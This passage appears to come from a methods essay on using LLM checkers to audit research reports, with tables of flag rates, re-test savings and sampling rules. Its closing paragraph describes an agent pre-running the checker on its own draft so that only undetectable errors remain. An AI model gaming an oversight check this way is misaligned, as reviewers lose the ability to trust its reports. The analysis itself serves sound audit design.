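*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives the rates for a system in which a model from one company audits work by a model from another. Dong tested it on ordinary programs, on scientific code and on data tables with planted faults. For the data tables, Dong also wrote a validator, an ordinary program that compares the data with their documentation. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to these rates to show how many re-tests with the checker would be as informative as 100 without it, for a very long list.

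| Automated checker | Wrong items flagged | Right items flagged | Re-tests if 15% are wrong | Re-tests if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 98 | 99 |
| Scientific code, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 88 | 95 |
| Data tables, model only | 46.4% | 2.9% | 72 | 81 |
| Data tables, model and validator | 80.0% | 2.9% | 39 | 55 |

A checker that finds three fifths of the faulty scientific code would save only 5% to 12% of the re-tests, because most of its flags would be false. The savings are smaller when errors are rarer. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a model judge reduces the variance most when the rate is near 50%.

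Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Only the combination of model and validator reaches 0.4 at both error rates. Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. MechEvalAgent caught most of the issues that experts found in interpretability projects and might do better than most of these checkers, but nobody has measured its correlation with errors in single claims.

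These savings apply to estimating the error rate. A checker who wants to rule out a high rate with a clean sample gains less, since the bound has to hold even if the machine missed every error. Suppose the machine flags 20 claims in the example report. If the checker re-tests all 20, ruling out ten or more wrong claims among the other 180 takes another 46 clean re-tests, chosen at random. The total is 66, compared with 51 for a plain random sample. The extra re-tests are worthwhile if they find errors for the author to correct.

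Using the checker's reliability to choose what to re-test doesn't save much either. Kim compared equal sampling with a plan that assigns more human reviews to the kinds of item where the model is less reliable. The plan saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when ρ² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the variance under equal sampling was only 7.7% higher than under the ideal allocation. For a mechanism report, the checker's scores are therefore probably more useful for calculating the estimate than for choosing which claims to re-test.

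### Blind spots

If the scores do influence the draw, every claim must keep some chance of selection. In Dong's results, the model auditor flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with shuffled target values. A checker who re-tested only flagged tables would have missed both faults.

Different tools miss different errors. In Dong's study of scientific results, a program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of the 25 in which a false result was copied consistently into every file. The model caught 23 of those 25. Such a program would give a result fabricated this way the lowest possible risk score.

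Giving unflagged claims a lower chance of selection means more draws are needed to rule out errors among them. Suppose the checker draws from the example report with replacement and gives half of all draws to the 20 flagged claims. Each of the other 180 then comes up 56% as often as under equal sampling. If ten of those 180 are wrong, a draw hits one of them 2.8% of the time instead of 5%, and ruling out that many errors takes 107 clean draws instead of 59. If the unflagged claims had no chance of selection, no number of draws would be enough.

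Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of human review for every item before they start. The minimum shouldn't be tiny, because each failure is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so a failed claim that had a 2% chance of a re-test would count as 50 failures.

A checker's accuracy in one setting also does not reliably predict its accuracy in another. When Dong reworded the auditor's task to name the one step under review, the share of correct scientific programs the auditor flagged over eight readings fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and the share of faulty programs it caught fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. In the same study, the share of faults caught by the model that had written the code was 46.9 percentage points lower than the outside auditor's.

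The biggest drop in the checker's usefulness may come from authors running it on their own drafts. An agent that does this can fix whatever the checker flags before anyone else sees the report. The remaining errors are then mostly ones the checker can't detect, so its scores may have almost no correlation with them, however well it did on a benchmark. A control variate adjusts to this as the re-tests come in, but a sample size planned from the benchmark's ρ² would be too small.
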